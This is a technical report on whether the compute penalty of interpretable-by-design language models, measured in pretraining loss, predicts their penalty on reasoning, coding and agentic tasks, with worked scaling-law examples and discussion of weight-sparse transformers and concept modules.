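# Whether an interpretability penalty measured in pretraining loss predicts the penalty on reasoning, coding and agentic tasks

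## What an interpretability penalty is and how it is converted into compute

A language model is a neural network that predicts text. In pretraining, developers split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and adjust the network's weights, the numbers inside it, so that it gives a higher probability to the token that actually comes next. The pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. Some developers also require that people be able to understand the model's inner workings. Models built this way usually have a slightly higher pretraining loss than ordinary models trained with the same computing power, and this difference is called the interpretability penalty.

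Most published measurements of the interpretability penalty are based on pretraining loss. A company choosing a model cares about abilities such as working through a mathematics problem, writing a correct program, or fixing a bug over several hours without help. It is an open question whether the penalty measured in loss predicts the penalty on those tasks.

### Loss, perplexity and what comes after pretraining

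Suppose a model gives probability p to the token that turns out to come next. Its surprise at that token is −ln p, in units called nats. A probability of one half costs 0.69 nats, one tenth costs 2.30, and certainty costs nothing. The pretraining loss is the average over a body of held-out text, N tokens long:

L = −(1/N) · Σ ln p(token i, given all earlier tokens)

Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so each can be computed from the other. A model with a loss of 2.5 has a perplexity of about 12, which means that on average it is as unsure as if it were choosing among 12 equally likely tokens. Predicting text well is equivalent to compressing it well, and *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that progress on compression is the main source of surprising new abilities.

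Differences that matter look small on this scale. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analysed figures that OpenAI had published for 13 of its models, starting with GPT-3.5, on held-out text from the company's codebase. Log perplexity fell by only about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, even though the models changed greatly over that period. After that it fell by about 0.156 a year.

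After pretraining, developers post-train the model with fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning teaches the model to solve science problems, write code and behave as a helpful assistant, and pretraining loss does not depend on it, as Kaplan notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Developers then test the model on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with a scoring rule, usually the share solved. The hardest benchmarks use agentic tasks, where the model works over many steps with tools. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes a simulated hacking exercise that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. None of the models AISI tested completed it until AISI let them use at least 30 million tokens.

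### Models built to be understood

A model is interpretable by design if its developers trained it under a constraint meant to make its internal workings understandable. In *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026) add the test that the understandable parts must lie on the path of the computation, so that changing them directly changes the output. The constraint might force most weights to zero, leaving each unit with few connections to trace, or it might pass the model's internal state through a layer of labelled concepts. Developers can instead train an ordinary model and study it afterwards with separate tools. This doesn't affect the model's performance, but the explanation may not match what the model computes. A constraint rules out some of the solutions that training could otherwise have found, so people expect it to make the model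 perform worse.

How much it costs decides whether anyone will use it. In a competitive market even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive, according to the essay *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, because customers of AI services can switch suppliers easily. The same essay allows that a tenfold or even hundredfold tax could be tolerable for AI systems that do safety research and have no rivals to undercut. (It counts the extra compute needed to run a model. The penalties below count the compute needed to train one.)

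Published estimates of the penalty vary widely. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram et al., 2025) estimates that its weight-sparse models, in which most weights are zero, need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary models of comparable capability, measured by pretraining loss. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail et al., 2026), from the company Guide Labs, describes the penalty from its concept layer as a small fixed offset in loss.

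### From a loss gap to a compute penalty

A gap in nats is hard to relate to a training budget, so researchers convert it into compute, the number of arithmetic operations that training takes. For a standard model, this is roughly six times the number of weights times the number of training tokens. Researchers first train ordinary models at several budgets and draw the curve L(C), the loss an ordinary model reaches with compute C. Then they train the constrained model with compute C and use the curve to find the smaller budget C′ at which an ordinary model reaches the same loss. The compute penalty is C/C′. If the constrained model takes 3 × 10²¹ operations to reach a loss that an ordinary model reaches with 10²¹, the penalty is 3. In this report, "loss penalty" means the compute penalty measured with pretraining loss.

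The comparison is fair only for a matched pair, meaning two models trained on the same data with the same compute that differ only in the constraint. Loss figures from different companies do not meet this condition. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic splits text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI does. This makes each token easier to predict, so the perplexity per token is lower even if the model is no better.

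Papers use several names for this conversion. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) uses a "compute ratio", which is the reciprocal of the penalty, so a ratio of 0.5 is a penalty of 2. It converts loss to compute because the same gap in loss corresponds to different gaps in compute, depending on the text and the size of the model. *LeRoPE* (2026), which tests a change to how models encode the position of words, reports a "compute multiplier" of the same kind.

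The loss figure can be misleading before it is converted into compute. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) replaced part of GPT-4's internal state with a reconstruction made from a small number of active features. The reconstruction scored 98.2% on a common measure, the share of loss recovered compared with deleting that state altogether. But the resulting loss was what a model with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute would reach, which is a loss penalty of 10.

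The compute penalty is still ambiguous because it can be read from either model's loss curve. C/C′ is read from the ordinary model's curve, by finding the smaller budget at which an ordinary model matches the constrained one. A developer who wants the constrained model to catch up with an ordinary model needs the constrained model's own curve to find how much more compute that would take. The two answers agree if and only if the penalty is the same at every scale.

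### A worked example

For their ordinary autoregressive models (the standard kind, which predict one token after another), Madsen and colleagues found that the best loss at each budget falls as compute to the power −0.060. So L(C) = a · C^(−0.060), and doubling compute lowers the loss by only about 4%. Write L for the ordinary model's loss at budget C and L′ for the constrained model's. Solving for C′, the constant a cancels:

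C/C′ = (L′/L)^(1/0.060) ≈ (L′/L)^16.7

A loss 1% higher therefore gives a penalty of 1.01^16.7, or 1.18, which means the constrained model used about 18% more compute than an ordinary model needs for the same result. A loss 5% higher gives a penalty of about 2.3. Across the exponent's 90% interval, 0.058 to 0.062, the penalty for a 5% higher loss varies only between 2.2 and 2.3.

The shape of the curve matters much more. Text is partly unpredictable, and no amount of compute lets a model guess the phone number of a stranger. Many researchers therefore add an irreducible term E, a floor that the loss approaches and never reaches:

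L(C) = E + K · C^(−γ), which gives C/C′ = ((L′ − E)/(L − E))^(1/γ)

With this curve, only the part of the loss above the floor counts. In *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) fitted a curve of this form to six small models and got E = 2.365, K = 6.647 × 10⁵ and γ = 0.317. They used it to convert the damage from repeated documents in training data into wasted compute. Loss increases of 2 to 4% corresponded to wasting 19 to 33% of the compute, a penalty between about 1.2 and 1.5.

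The penalties below come from putting the same percentage gaps into their curve at different budgets, starting from 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations, the budget of their largest model.

| Constrained model's loss | Power law with no floor, any budget | With floor, 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations | With floor, 100 times that | With floor, 1,000 times that |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% higher | 1.18 | 1.17 | 1.7 | 2.8 |
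| 5% higher | 2.3 | 2.1 | 8.3 | 29 |

The two formulas nearly agree at the starting budget because the two curves happen to have almost the same slope there. At larger budgets their results diverge widely. The last two columns illustrate the calculation and are not a forecast, since six points are barely enough to fit three constants, let alone to extrapolate a thousandfold. The direction of the difference is general, however, because when the loss is near its floor, a small percentage of it is a large share of the reduction that more compute can still achieve.

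Conversely, the loss gap can shrink while the compute penalty stays constant. If a constraint always doubles the compute needed to reach a given loss, the gap on this curve is 0.14 nats at the starting budget and 0.016 nats at a thousand times that budget. A chart of raw loss would make the constrained model appear to be catching up.

Including a floor can improve extrapolation. When Madsen and colleagues used their small concept-layer models to predict the loss of their 8-billion-parameter one, a pure power law missed by 0.47 nats and a fit with a floor missed by 0.11. But nobody can measure the floor directly. They estimate it at 1.86 for ordinary autoregressive models, with a 90% interval from 1.52 to 1.93. The floor also depends on the text. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) puts it at 1.84 for a general web corpus and 1.69 for a more heavily filtered version.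 *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* leaves the floor out on purpose, so that every loss has some equivalent in compute. *LeRoPE* draws straight lines between measured points instead of choosing a formula, which overstates the multiplier where the points are far apart. A quoted loss penalty therefore depends partly on the convention used, and for large gaps or large models the convention can matter more than the measurement.

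### Task penalties

The same method works for any score that rises with compute. Let S(C) be the score that ordinary models reach on a task after training with compute C. To get the task penalty, we find the compute at which S(C) equals the constrained model's score and divide as before. A model has a separate penalty for each task, even though it has only one loss penalty on a given body of text.

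These need not be equal, and even loss penalties can differ from one kind of text to another. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) compares ordinary models with models whose developers filtered a chosen subject out of the training data, and computes the penalty on text about that subject. On that text, the filtered models improve more slowly as compute grows, so their penalty gets worse with scale. The filter was meant to have this effect, but an interpretability constraint could do something similar by accident if it obstructed the kind of computation that one sort of task relies on.

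Forecasters already routinely convert benchmark scores into compute. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* merges many benchmarks into one capability scale and estimates that developers need about six times less training compute each year to reach the same capability. The conversion is unreliable for a single constrained model on a single benchmark. Small models score at chance on hard problems, and strong models eventually get nearly everything right, so the curve of score against compute is flat at both ends and a score there can't be matched to a particular amount of compute. Between those ends, sampling noise makes the estimate imprecise. On a test of 1,000 questions, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 1.6 points. If tenfold more compute would raise the score by 10 points, that error alone corresponds to a factor of about 1.4 in compute, so the test could not reliably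 detect a penalty of 1.18.

Scores on agentic tasks also depend on how long the testers let the model work. AISI notes that a fixed token budget cuts off the longest tasks first, so a failure may only mean that the budget ran out. Measuring the penalty on agentic tasks requires comparing models with the same token budget, post-training and tools. Otherwise the result mixes the effect of the interpretability constraint with the effects of differences in those conditions.

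Researchers report loss for several reasons. Measuring it takes one pass over held-out text, with no tools or grading. It averages over a huge number of predictions (Chudnovsky and colleagues used about 150 million tokens), so it changes smoothly and registers small differences. It is also informative for models far too weak for serious work, as most interpretable models have been. OpenAI, for instance, tested its weight-sparse models on 20 simple tasks that required choosing between two continuations of a line of Python code, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. Such a model would score zero if asked to repair a software repository, so that test would provide no information. Loss also predicts fairly well how strong a model will be after pretraining, at least for ordinary models, which is partly why Kaplan calls it an excellent research tool.

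For a constrained model, that last step assumes that pretraining affects a task score only through the model's loss, and that the same rule relates loss to score in constrained and ordinary models. If so, a constrained model scores the same as an ordinary model with equal loss, C′ is the same budget in both calculations, and every task penalty equals the loss penalty. The penalty on a task is larger than the loss penalty if the constrained model scores lower than an ordinary model with equal loss, and smaller if it scores higher. The question is therefore whether constrained and ordinary models with equal loss perform equally well and, if not, which tasks suffer most.

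## Why models with equal loss can differ in ability

Pretraining loss is an average over every token of the test text, so two models can have the same loss but make their errors on different tokens. They can also compute their predictions in different ways, and some architectures can't represent certain computations. However, there is good evidence that loss predicts ability very well among ordinary models.

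### Averaging over tokens

Suppose a constraint raises a model's loss by 1 nat on 1% of tokens and leaves the rest unchanged. The average loss rises by only 0.01 nats. For a model with a loss of 2.5, that is a compute penalty of about 1.07 under the power law without a floor. But on the affected tokens, the probability of the correct token is divided by e, falling from, say, 0.90 to 0.33. If a task requires the model to get ten such tokens right, its chance of success falls from 35% to about 0.002%. If the same average increase were spread evenly over all tokens, the probability of getting each of those ten right would fall from 0.90 to 0.89, and the model would still succeed about 32% of the time.

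(This assumes that the model picks tokens at random according to its probabilities. If it always outputs the likeliest token, the drop to 0.33 matters only where some wrong token overtakes the right one.)

The evidence on whether real tasks depend on so few tokens is mixed. Fang and colleagues picked out the tokens whose probability depends strongly on distant context, about 9% of natural text. Perplexity on these key tokens had a correlation of about −0.96 with task performance, and perplexity on the other 91% had almost none, according to *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025). Those results concern long inputs, where ordinary perplexity predicts performance much less well than it does on short texts (*A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling*, 2025). *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) found that ordinary perplexity did better on short chains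 of reasoning, with a rank correlation of 0.82 on one model, Gemma-3 4B, against about 0.6 for the key-token measure. The chains were probably too short for a correction based on distant context to help.

It is also hard to tell in advance which tokens matter. Prins, Punzo and colleagues (2026), in *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?*, gave four open models pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "Katherine can't help herself" and "Katherine can't help himself". On two of their grammar tests, the deciding words explained at most half of the difference in perplexity.

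As an output gets longer, the effect of a single mistake on its average loss can shrink to zero. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a common type of transformer, the standard architecture for language models, on the task of copying a string of bits. If the model copies some string with certainty at every length, there are other strings that it copies wrongly, and its loss on these tends to zero as they get longer. For example, take a long run of zeros, and the same run with the last bit changed to a one. The longer the string, the less the changed bit affects the model's output, until the model produces all zeros in both cases and so gets the last bit of the second string wrong. The proof assumes a cap on the surprise at any single token, so this mistake adds a bounded amount to the total loss, which tends to zero when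 divided by the length. The researchers observed the same trend in a small transformer and, with more noise, in Gemma 3 4B.

Loss also depends on both accuracy and confidence. In an example that follows Veličković and colleagues, two models answer yes-or-no questions, and each is equally confident in all its answers. The first is right 80% of the time but 95% confident, which gives it a loss of 0.64 nats. The second is right 70% of the time and 70% confident, and its loss is lower, at 0.61 nats, even though it is right less often. If a constraint mainly disturbed a model's confidence rather than its answers, the task penalty would therefore be smaller than the loss penalty.

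### Errors over many steps

Suppose a model gets each step of a task right with probability p, independently of the other steps, and a single wrong step ruins the task. Then it completes t steps with probability p^t. Over 100 steps, a model with 99% accuracy per step succeeds 37% of the time, and one with 98% accuracy succeeds 13% of the time. The longest task each can complete half the time is ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps, about 69 for the first model and 34 for the second. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses this relationship to argue that small gains in step accuracy can greatly extend the length of the tasks a model can complete.

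Longer tasks can widen the gap in scores between a constrained model and an ordinary one with the same compute without increasing the compute penalty. The compute penalty compares the constrained model with an ordinary model that matches it on a smaller budget. If two models with equal loss also have the same step accuracy p, they have the same chance p^t of completing a task of t steps, so the task penalty equals the loss penalty at every task length. Compounding affects the compute penalty only if step accuracy differs at equal loss, which would happen if the constraint mainly worsened predictions of the tokens that decide each step.

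The formula also assumes that accuracy stays constant and that any mistake makes the task fail. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* notes that real models' accuracy changes during a task and that they sometimes correct themselves. If both models above noticed and repaired 90% of their wrong steps, they would succeed 90% and 82% of the time instead of 37% and 13%. But models may differ in how well they correct themselves. At 99% step accuracy, a model that repairs 90% of its mistakes would complete 100 steps 90% of the time, compared with 61% for a model that repairs half of them.

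*Beyond Exponential Decay* objects to applying the formula token by token. It argues that errors are correlated and concentrated on a small share of key tokens, so the chance of success falls much more slowly with length than the formula implies. If that's right, accuracy on the key tokens matters even more.

### Solutions that post-training can find

Reinforcement learning can only reinforce a correct solution if the model sometimes produces it. In *The Coverage Principle*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) measure this by the share of responses in the data distribution to which the model gives a probability at least N times lower than the true one. They prove that taking the best of N attempts works if and only if this share is small.

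The part of the loss above its floor is the average of the logarithm of the same ratio, and very different models can have the same average. Suppose one model's log probability is 1 nat too low on every response, while another's is exactly right on 90% of responses and 10 nats too low on the other 10%. Both are 1 nat too low on average. In 100 attempts, the first model could produce any of the responses, but the second will almost never produce one from that 10%, because it gives them about 1/22,000 of the probability they should have. In an experiment on graph problems, Chen and colleagues found that coverage sometimes got worse during training while the loss kept improving.

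Encouragingly, they also prove that next-token training tends to produce good coverage, and does so faster than it lowers the loss on whole sequences. In the graph experiment, coverage at the end of training was no worse for longer sequences, even though the total excess loss grew in proportion to their length. The main proofs assume that some setting of the weights reproduces the data distribution exactly. An interpretability constraint could make that assumption false, though one of their additional results covers cases where it fails.

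### Different solutions with the same loss

Many settings of a network's weights can give the same loss, and training tends to find some of them rather than others, a tendency known as implicit bias. To isolate it, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, generated artificial text from a known grammar, which let them calculate the lowest possible loss, 3.196 nats. They trained models to predict a hidden word in the middle of a sentence, rather than the next word, until the loss nearly reached this minimum. They then measured how well a simple classifier could recover grammatical structure from each model's internal features.

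| Model | Pretraining loss | Grammar task A | Grammar task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, normal training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Same transformer, trained to have less useful features | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Lookup table of the exact probabilities | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The lookup table has the lowest possible loss but the worst features. Liu and colleagues also found that larger models were 2.0 to 6.9 percentage points more accurate than smaller ones with almost the same loss on three datasets. Accuracy kept rising when training continued after the loss had stopped falling.

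Liu and colleagues explain these results by flatness, meaning how little the loss changes when the weights move slightly. Because text is partly unpredictable, each batch of training data shifts the weights even when the loss is as low as it can be. They prove that these shifts are largest in the directions where the loss curves most steeply, and that over time this moves the weights towards flatter regions. In their experiments, the flatter models had better features.

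The proof linking flatness to useful features covers only a toy language of matching brackets. One network solves the pretraining task in this language with two neurons that compare the number of left and right brackets. Another uses many random neurons, whose contributions partly cancel, and in effect memorises the answers. Both predict perfectly, but the first network is flatter, and only it also works on strings that break the rules of the language.

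This evidence only partly applies to large language models. The effects were clearest near the lowest possible loss, which is currently too expensive to reach on real text. Two models at that minimum also give the same probabilities, so they would answer prompts resembling their training text in the same way. The difference in their features would show up when developers train them further.

### What an architecture can represent

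In a transformer, attention lets each token draw directly on all earlier tokens. Some alternatives, such as Mamba, save memory by compressing all earlier tokens into a fixed-size state. *Repeat After Me* (Jelassi, Brandfonbrener et al., 2024) proves that such a model can't reliably copy a random string that contains more information than its state can hold.

The proof is a counting argument. A vocabulary of D tokens gives D^L possible strings of length L. Once the model has read its input, its state determines everything it writes, so a model with S possible states can produce at most S different outputs. If all strings are equally likely, the model copies correctly with probability at most S/D^L, and each additional token divides this bound by D. A state of 1,000 numbers with 32 bits each can store about 2,000 random tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000.

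A two-layer transformer can copy much longer strings by searching the input for the last n tokens it wrote and outputting the token that follows them. This fails only if some sequence of n tokens occurs twice in the input. For a random string of length L over an alphabet of D tokens, the probability of such a repeat is below L²/Dⁿ, which is less than one in 200,000 for 1,000 letters and n = 8. The required width grows only with the logarithm of L.

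Ordinary text rarely requires copying long passages exactly, so being bad at this barely raises a model's average loss. Jelassi and colleagues found that Mamba models had slightly lower perplexity than comparable transformers but were much worse at finding a number in a long phone book.

Mixture-of-experts models contain many sub-networks, called experts, and send each token through only a few, so developers can add weights without adding much computation. In *Mixture of Parrots*, Jelassi, Mohri and colleagues (2024) prove that in a one-layer model, extra experts help with memorising but can't make up for insufficient width (width is the number of values that represent each token).

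The reasoning problem is to decide whether a graph contains a two-step path between two given points. Such a path exists exactly when the two points have a neighbour in common. If two people each hold one point's list of neighbours, a known result in communication complexity shows that they can't always determine whether the lists overlap without exchanging a number of bits proportional to the length of the lists. In a one-layer transformer, information from the two lists is combined only in attention, whose capacity depends on the width and the number of attention heads. The experts come after attention, so adding more of them can't recover information that attention didn't pass on. A wide enough ordinary model can solve the problem. The theorem doesn't rule out that a narrow model with more layers could solve it too.

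The number of weights limits how much a model can memorise. There are 2ⁿ ways to assign yes-or-no labels to n inputs, and a network with W weights of c bits each can represent at most 2^(cW) functions. An ordinary model therefore needs roughly n weights to memorise n arbitrary labels, and it uses all of them on every token. A mixture of experts can divide the inputs among its experts. For a million random inputs of dimension 100, using 100 experts reduces the weights used per token from about a million to about 20,000, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

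Two models can reach the same loss but differ in how many facts they store and how well they reason. Jelassi and colleagues found that, at equal perplexity, mixture-of-experts models were better than dense models on knowledge and about equal on reasoning. But Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025) found in *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks* that reasoning also varied at equal loss.

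### The case for trusting loss

The opposing argument is that good prediction requires the abilities people care about. If a document contains "17 × 24 =", a model that can't multiply will usually give the next tokens too low a probability, which raises its loss. This argument holds in the limit, because all models that reach the lowest possible loss assign the same, correct probabilities wherever the training distribution has text.

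The guarantee is weak for models above the floor. If a model's loss is δ above the floor on average, its excess loss on a share f of tokens could be as high as δ/f. On Chudnovsky and colleagues' fitted curve, a model with 1,000 times the compute of their largest one would still be about 0.06 nats above the floor, so its excess loss could be as high as about 6 nats on 1% of tokens.

The empirical case that models with equal loss have similar ability is much stronger. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models with 300 million to 32 billion weights, using the same architecture and mixture of English and Chinese text. They tested the models on 12 benchmarks and plotted the scores against pretraining loss. Models of all sizes fell on the same curve, so a small model trained for a long time scored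 about the same as a large model that reached the same loss sooner. In the three models they trained on the most text, the rank correlation between loss and score ranged from −0.80 on MMLU, a set of exam questions, to −0.996 on factual questions.

On four of the harder benchmarks, including MMLU and the arithmetic word problems of GSM8K, models did no better than chance until their loss fell to about 2.2, then improved steadily. Du and colleagues checked whether the threshold on the exam questions came from scoring answers as right or wrong, and found that it remained when they used the probability of the correct answer instead. Results for two other families of transformers, LLaMA and Pythia, also supported a shared curve of score against loss, except during an early part of the largest LLaMA model's training.

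These models are all similar, though, and Du and colleagues say that they did not study fundamentally different architectures. The models probably share a curve because similar models trained on the same text learn skills in roughly the same order. Loss then measures how far a model has progressed, and these models happen to begin solving word problems at a loss of 2.2. A constraint that made arithmetic harder to learn relative to everything else would change the order. A model that was 1 nat worse than these on the 1% of tokens involving arithmetic could still reach a loss of 2.2 by being about 0.01 nats better on all the others.

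Even a slightly lower loss threshold would make the task penalty larger than the loss penalty. Suppose a constrained model began to solve word problems at a loss of 2.15 instead of 2.2. Under the power law without a floor, an ordinary model needs about 1.5 times as much compute to lower its loss from 2.2 to 2.15. The task penalty at that point would be about 1.5 times the loss penalty.

### Predictions for interpretable models

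If ability depends only on loss, interpretable and ordinary models trained on the same text should fall on one curve when their scores are plotted against loss. By the averaging argument, interpretable models should fall below that curve on tasks where the constraint makes the decisive tokens harder to predict. Researchers could check for this before running any benchmark by comparing the loss on each token between an interpretable and an ordinary model with equal average loss. If the differences are concentrated on the tokens that decide each step, compounding errors would widen the gap in scores on longer tasks.

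The theorems on copying and on experts apply to interpretable models only by analogy. Weight-sparse models and models with concept layers can keep full attention, so the limit on copying doesn't apply to those that do. Weight sparsity is in one respect the opposite of adding experts, because it removes weights and can leave the width unchanged. The counting argument suggests that weight-sparse models will lack room for facts, but the width argument gives no reason to expect them to be bad at the graph problem. The attention matrices in the solution that Jelassi and colleagues construct are zero except on one diagonal, so the solution is already extremely sparse, although training might not find it.

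A concept layer may include a remainder term, which carries information that its concepts don't capture. Without one, the layer could discard details such as a variable's name or the digits of an intermediate result. Losing these would hurt coding and mathematics more than general text.

Implicit bias could help or hurt the interpretable model. A weight-sparse model is an ordinary network with most weights set to zero, so ordinary training could have produced it but didn't. The same is true of the smaller models Liu and colleagues tested, which did worse than larger ones at equal loss. But in the bracket language, the network with two counting neurons is both the easiest to understand and the one with the most useful features. Either effect would be most visible after post-training. A lack of coverage would also show up then, but testers could look for it before post-training by giving both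 models many attempts at each problem. If the constraint has made some correct solutions extremely unlikely, the interpretable model will still be behind after 100 attempts.

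## Interpretable models measured by pretraining loss

The two best-documented measurements of the loss penalty differ by orders of magnitude. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI put the penalty for their weight-sparse models at a factor of 100 to 1,000, while Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs describe the penalty for their concept module as small and fixed. Much of the difference comes from how much of the network each team constrained. OpenAI's constraint applies to nearly every weight, while the concept module rewrites only the network's final internal state. Other methods include sparse attention and sparse features, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists among the ways to design interpretability into a model.

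### Weight-sparse transformers

In an ordinary transformer, each neuron (a unit that computes a single number) takes input from hundreds or thousands of others. Gao and colleagues wanted each neuron to have only a few connections. They trained their models in nearly the usual way, but after every update they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They kept all the weights at first, then gradually reduced the number over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero at the end. Gao and colleagues also kept only about a quarter of the activations, the values that neurons pass on.

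The models were small. Most had eight layers and a context length of 256 tokens. They were trained on up to 35 billion tokens of Python code generated by earlier OpenAI models.

The team measured interpretability with the 20 two-choice tasks mentioned earlier. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit, a part of the network that can still do the task with everything else frozen at its average value, and counted its connections. At equal pretraining loss, circuits in a weight-sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model, which has no sparsity constraint.

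The circuit that closes a string with the matching quotation mark has only nine connections. Near the input, one neuron detects quotation marks and another distinguishes single from double. Later in the network, an attention head finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the string. Each of the three circuits that Gao and colleagues studied by hand took about a day of a researcher's time.

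Part of the compute penalty comes from hardware. Graphics chips are fast at multiplying large, solid blocks of numbers, and scattering zeros through a matrix doesn't reduce the number of blocks. An H100 chip performs about 989 trillion operations per second on its block-multiplying units and about 60 trillion on everything else. Skipping the zeros could therefore save time only if fewer than about 6% of the weights are nonzero (60/989), and Gao and colleagues found that in practice it helped only below 1%. Their training setup couldn't skip the zeros, so in the sparsest models about 999 of every 1,000 multiplications by a weight were by zero. Better software could remove some of this waste. But choosing which weights to keep requires computing updates for all of them, including the zeros, and Gao and colleagues think weight-sparse models are unlikely ever to be as efficient as dense ones.

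Compute wasted on multiplying by zero raises the penalty by the same factor on every task. If it makes training take ten times as much compute, it multiplies the loss penalty and every task penalty by ten. Only the rest of the penalty, which reflects what the constrained model fails to learn, can differ between tasks. Nobody has separated the two parts for weight-sparse models. If most of the factor of 100 to 1,000 is waste, the ratio of task penalties to the loss penalty should be closer to one than such a large factor suggests.

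The range also depends on how sparse the developer makes the model. Forcing more weights to zero while keeping the total number fixed raises the loss but shrinks the circuits. Widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed lowers the loss and also shrinks the circuits. Longer training lowers the loss but generally makes the circuits larger. Gao and colleagues have not yet scaled past tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the models interpretable.

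### Which tokens weight-sparse models find hard

Gao and colleagues also compared the losses of sparse and dense models on individual tokens. The losses were strongly correlated, about as strongly as those of two dense models trained from different random initializations. This is close to the earlier suggestion to look for tokens that an interpretable model predicts unusually badly. If weight sparsity had made a large class of tokens much harder to predict relative to the rest, the correlation should have been lower. So the result is some evidence that sparse and dense models learn similar things, which would have to be true for the loss penalty to predict task penalties.

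A correlation over all tokens is weak evidence, though, because it mostly reflects how much tokens differ in difficulty. For example, the name of a new variable is usually harder to predict than a closing bracket, whatever the model. Suppose the losses of individual tokens have a standard deviation of 2 nats, and a constraint adds 1 nat on a random 1% of tokens. The correlation falls from 1 to 0.999, a drop too small to distinguish from the normal variation between training runs. Yet in the earlier example, a change of this size made a task with ten decisive tokens almost impossible.

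A result on nested lists supports the same conclusion. To decide whether to close one bracket or two, the weight-sparse model detects opening brackets and averages that signal over the whole context. Gao and colleagues predicted from the circuit that a long list would dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets. It did, and dense models of similar capability made the same mistake. Sparse and dense models therefore share at least one specific weakness, although the evidence comes from a single toy task.

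### Concept modules

A transformer finishes its computation with an internal state h, a list of numbers for each position in the text. An output layer turns h into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and a higher logit means a higher probability. The concept module sits just before the output layer and rewrites h as a sum of three parts:

h̄ = k̂ + û + ε

- k̂ = Σ kᵢKᵢ is the contribution of 33,732 labelled concepts, such as a topic or a tone. Each kᵢ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly the model detects concept i, and Kᵢ is a direction that the model learns for it.
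- û = Σ uⱼUⱼ is the same for 101,196 unlabelled concepts, which the model finds during training.
- ε = h − k̂ − û is the remainder.

If W_y is the output layer's list of weights for token y, the logit of that token is

ℓ_y = k̂·W_y + û·W_y + ε·W_y

The three terms add up exactly, and the first two split into one term per concept, so a user can see how much each concept raised or lowered any token's score. Guide Labs used an automatic annotator to label the training text with concepts so that the model could learn to detect them.

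Since ε is whatever the concepts leave out, h̄ always equals h, so the finished model makes the same predictions as it would if h went straight to the output layer. The module affects the model during training, when Guide Labs randomly removes some of ε, sometimes replaces the model's detections with the correct labels, and penalises the model for failing to detect concepts. Any harm to prediction must come from this training or from the extra arithmetic.

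To measure the interpretability penalty, Madsen and colleagues trained four families of models on the same web text: autoregressive models, diffusion models, and both kinds with a concept module. The diffusion models learn to fill in hidden tokens within a block, instead of only predicting the next token. At each of four compute budgets, they trained models of four to six sizes and estimated the lowest achievable loss. The table gives the exponents of the resulting power laws and the loss floors from a separate fit, with 90% intervals in brackets.

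| Family | Exponent of loss in compute | Floor (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | −0.060 (−0.062 to −0.058) | 1.86 (1.52 to 1.93) |
| Autoregressive with concepts | −0.070 (−0.072 to −0.067) | 1.19 (0.49 to 1.59) |
| Diffusion | −0.053 (−0.057 to −0.049) | 2.66 (1.95 to 2.84) |
| Diffusion with concepts | −0.072 (−0.075 to −0.069) | 1.94 (0.14 to 2.47) |

Madsen and colleagues conclude that the module shifts the exponents by a small, fixed amount for each kind of model and that the interpretability penalty does not grow with scale. The company had made a similar claim the year before in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025), which called interpretability a "fixed tax". Ismail and colleagues found nearly parallel lines for models with and without the module, both for loss and for average error on five multiple-choice benchmarks.

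### Is the offset small and fixed?

A shift in the exponent is not a fixed offset in loss. In both pairs the loss of the concept models falls faster, so the gap narrows as compute grows. Reading the penalty from the ordinary models' curve, as before, gives for the autoregressive pair

C/C′ ∝ C^(1 − 0.070/0.060) = C^(−0.17)

so each tenfold increase in compute divides the penalty by about 1.5. For the diffusion pair it divides the penalty by about 2.3. Taken literally, the fits imply that the concept models eventually overtake the ordinary ones.

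Madsen and colleagues instead think the fitted slopes are too steep because every model, however small, includes the same library of concepts. The next table shows how much this matters. Its last column applies their formula for compute per token to the model sizes they trained.

| Weights outside the module | Module's share of all weights | Compute per token, relative to the same model without the module |
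|---|---|---|
| 9 million | 89% | 2.9 |
| 198 million | 38% | 1.31 |
| 780 million | 18% | 1.14 |
| 5.7 billion | 5% | 1.04 |

With the same budget, the smallest model can be trained on only about a third as much text if it has a concept module. This raises loss much more for small concept models than for large ones, which makes the curve steeper. The steep slope did not continue at larger scale. Guide Labs' 8-billion-parameter model, Steerling-8B, had a loss of 2.72, well above what the power law had predicted.

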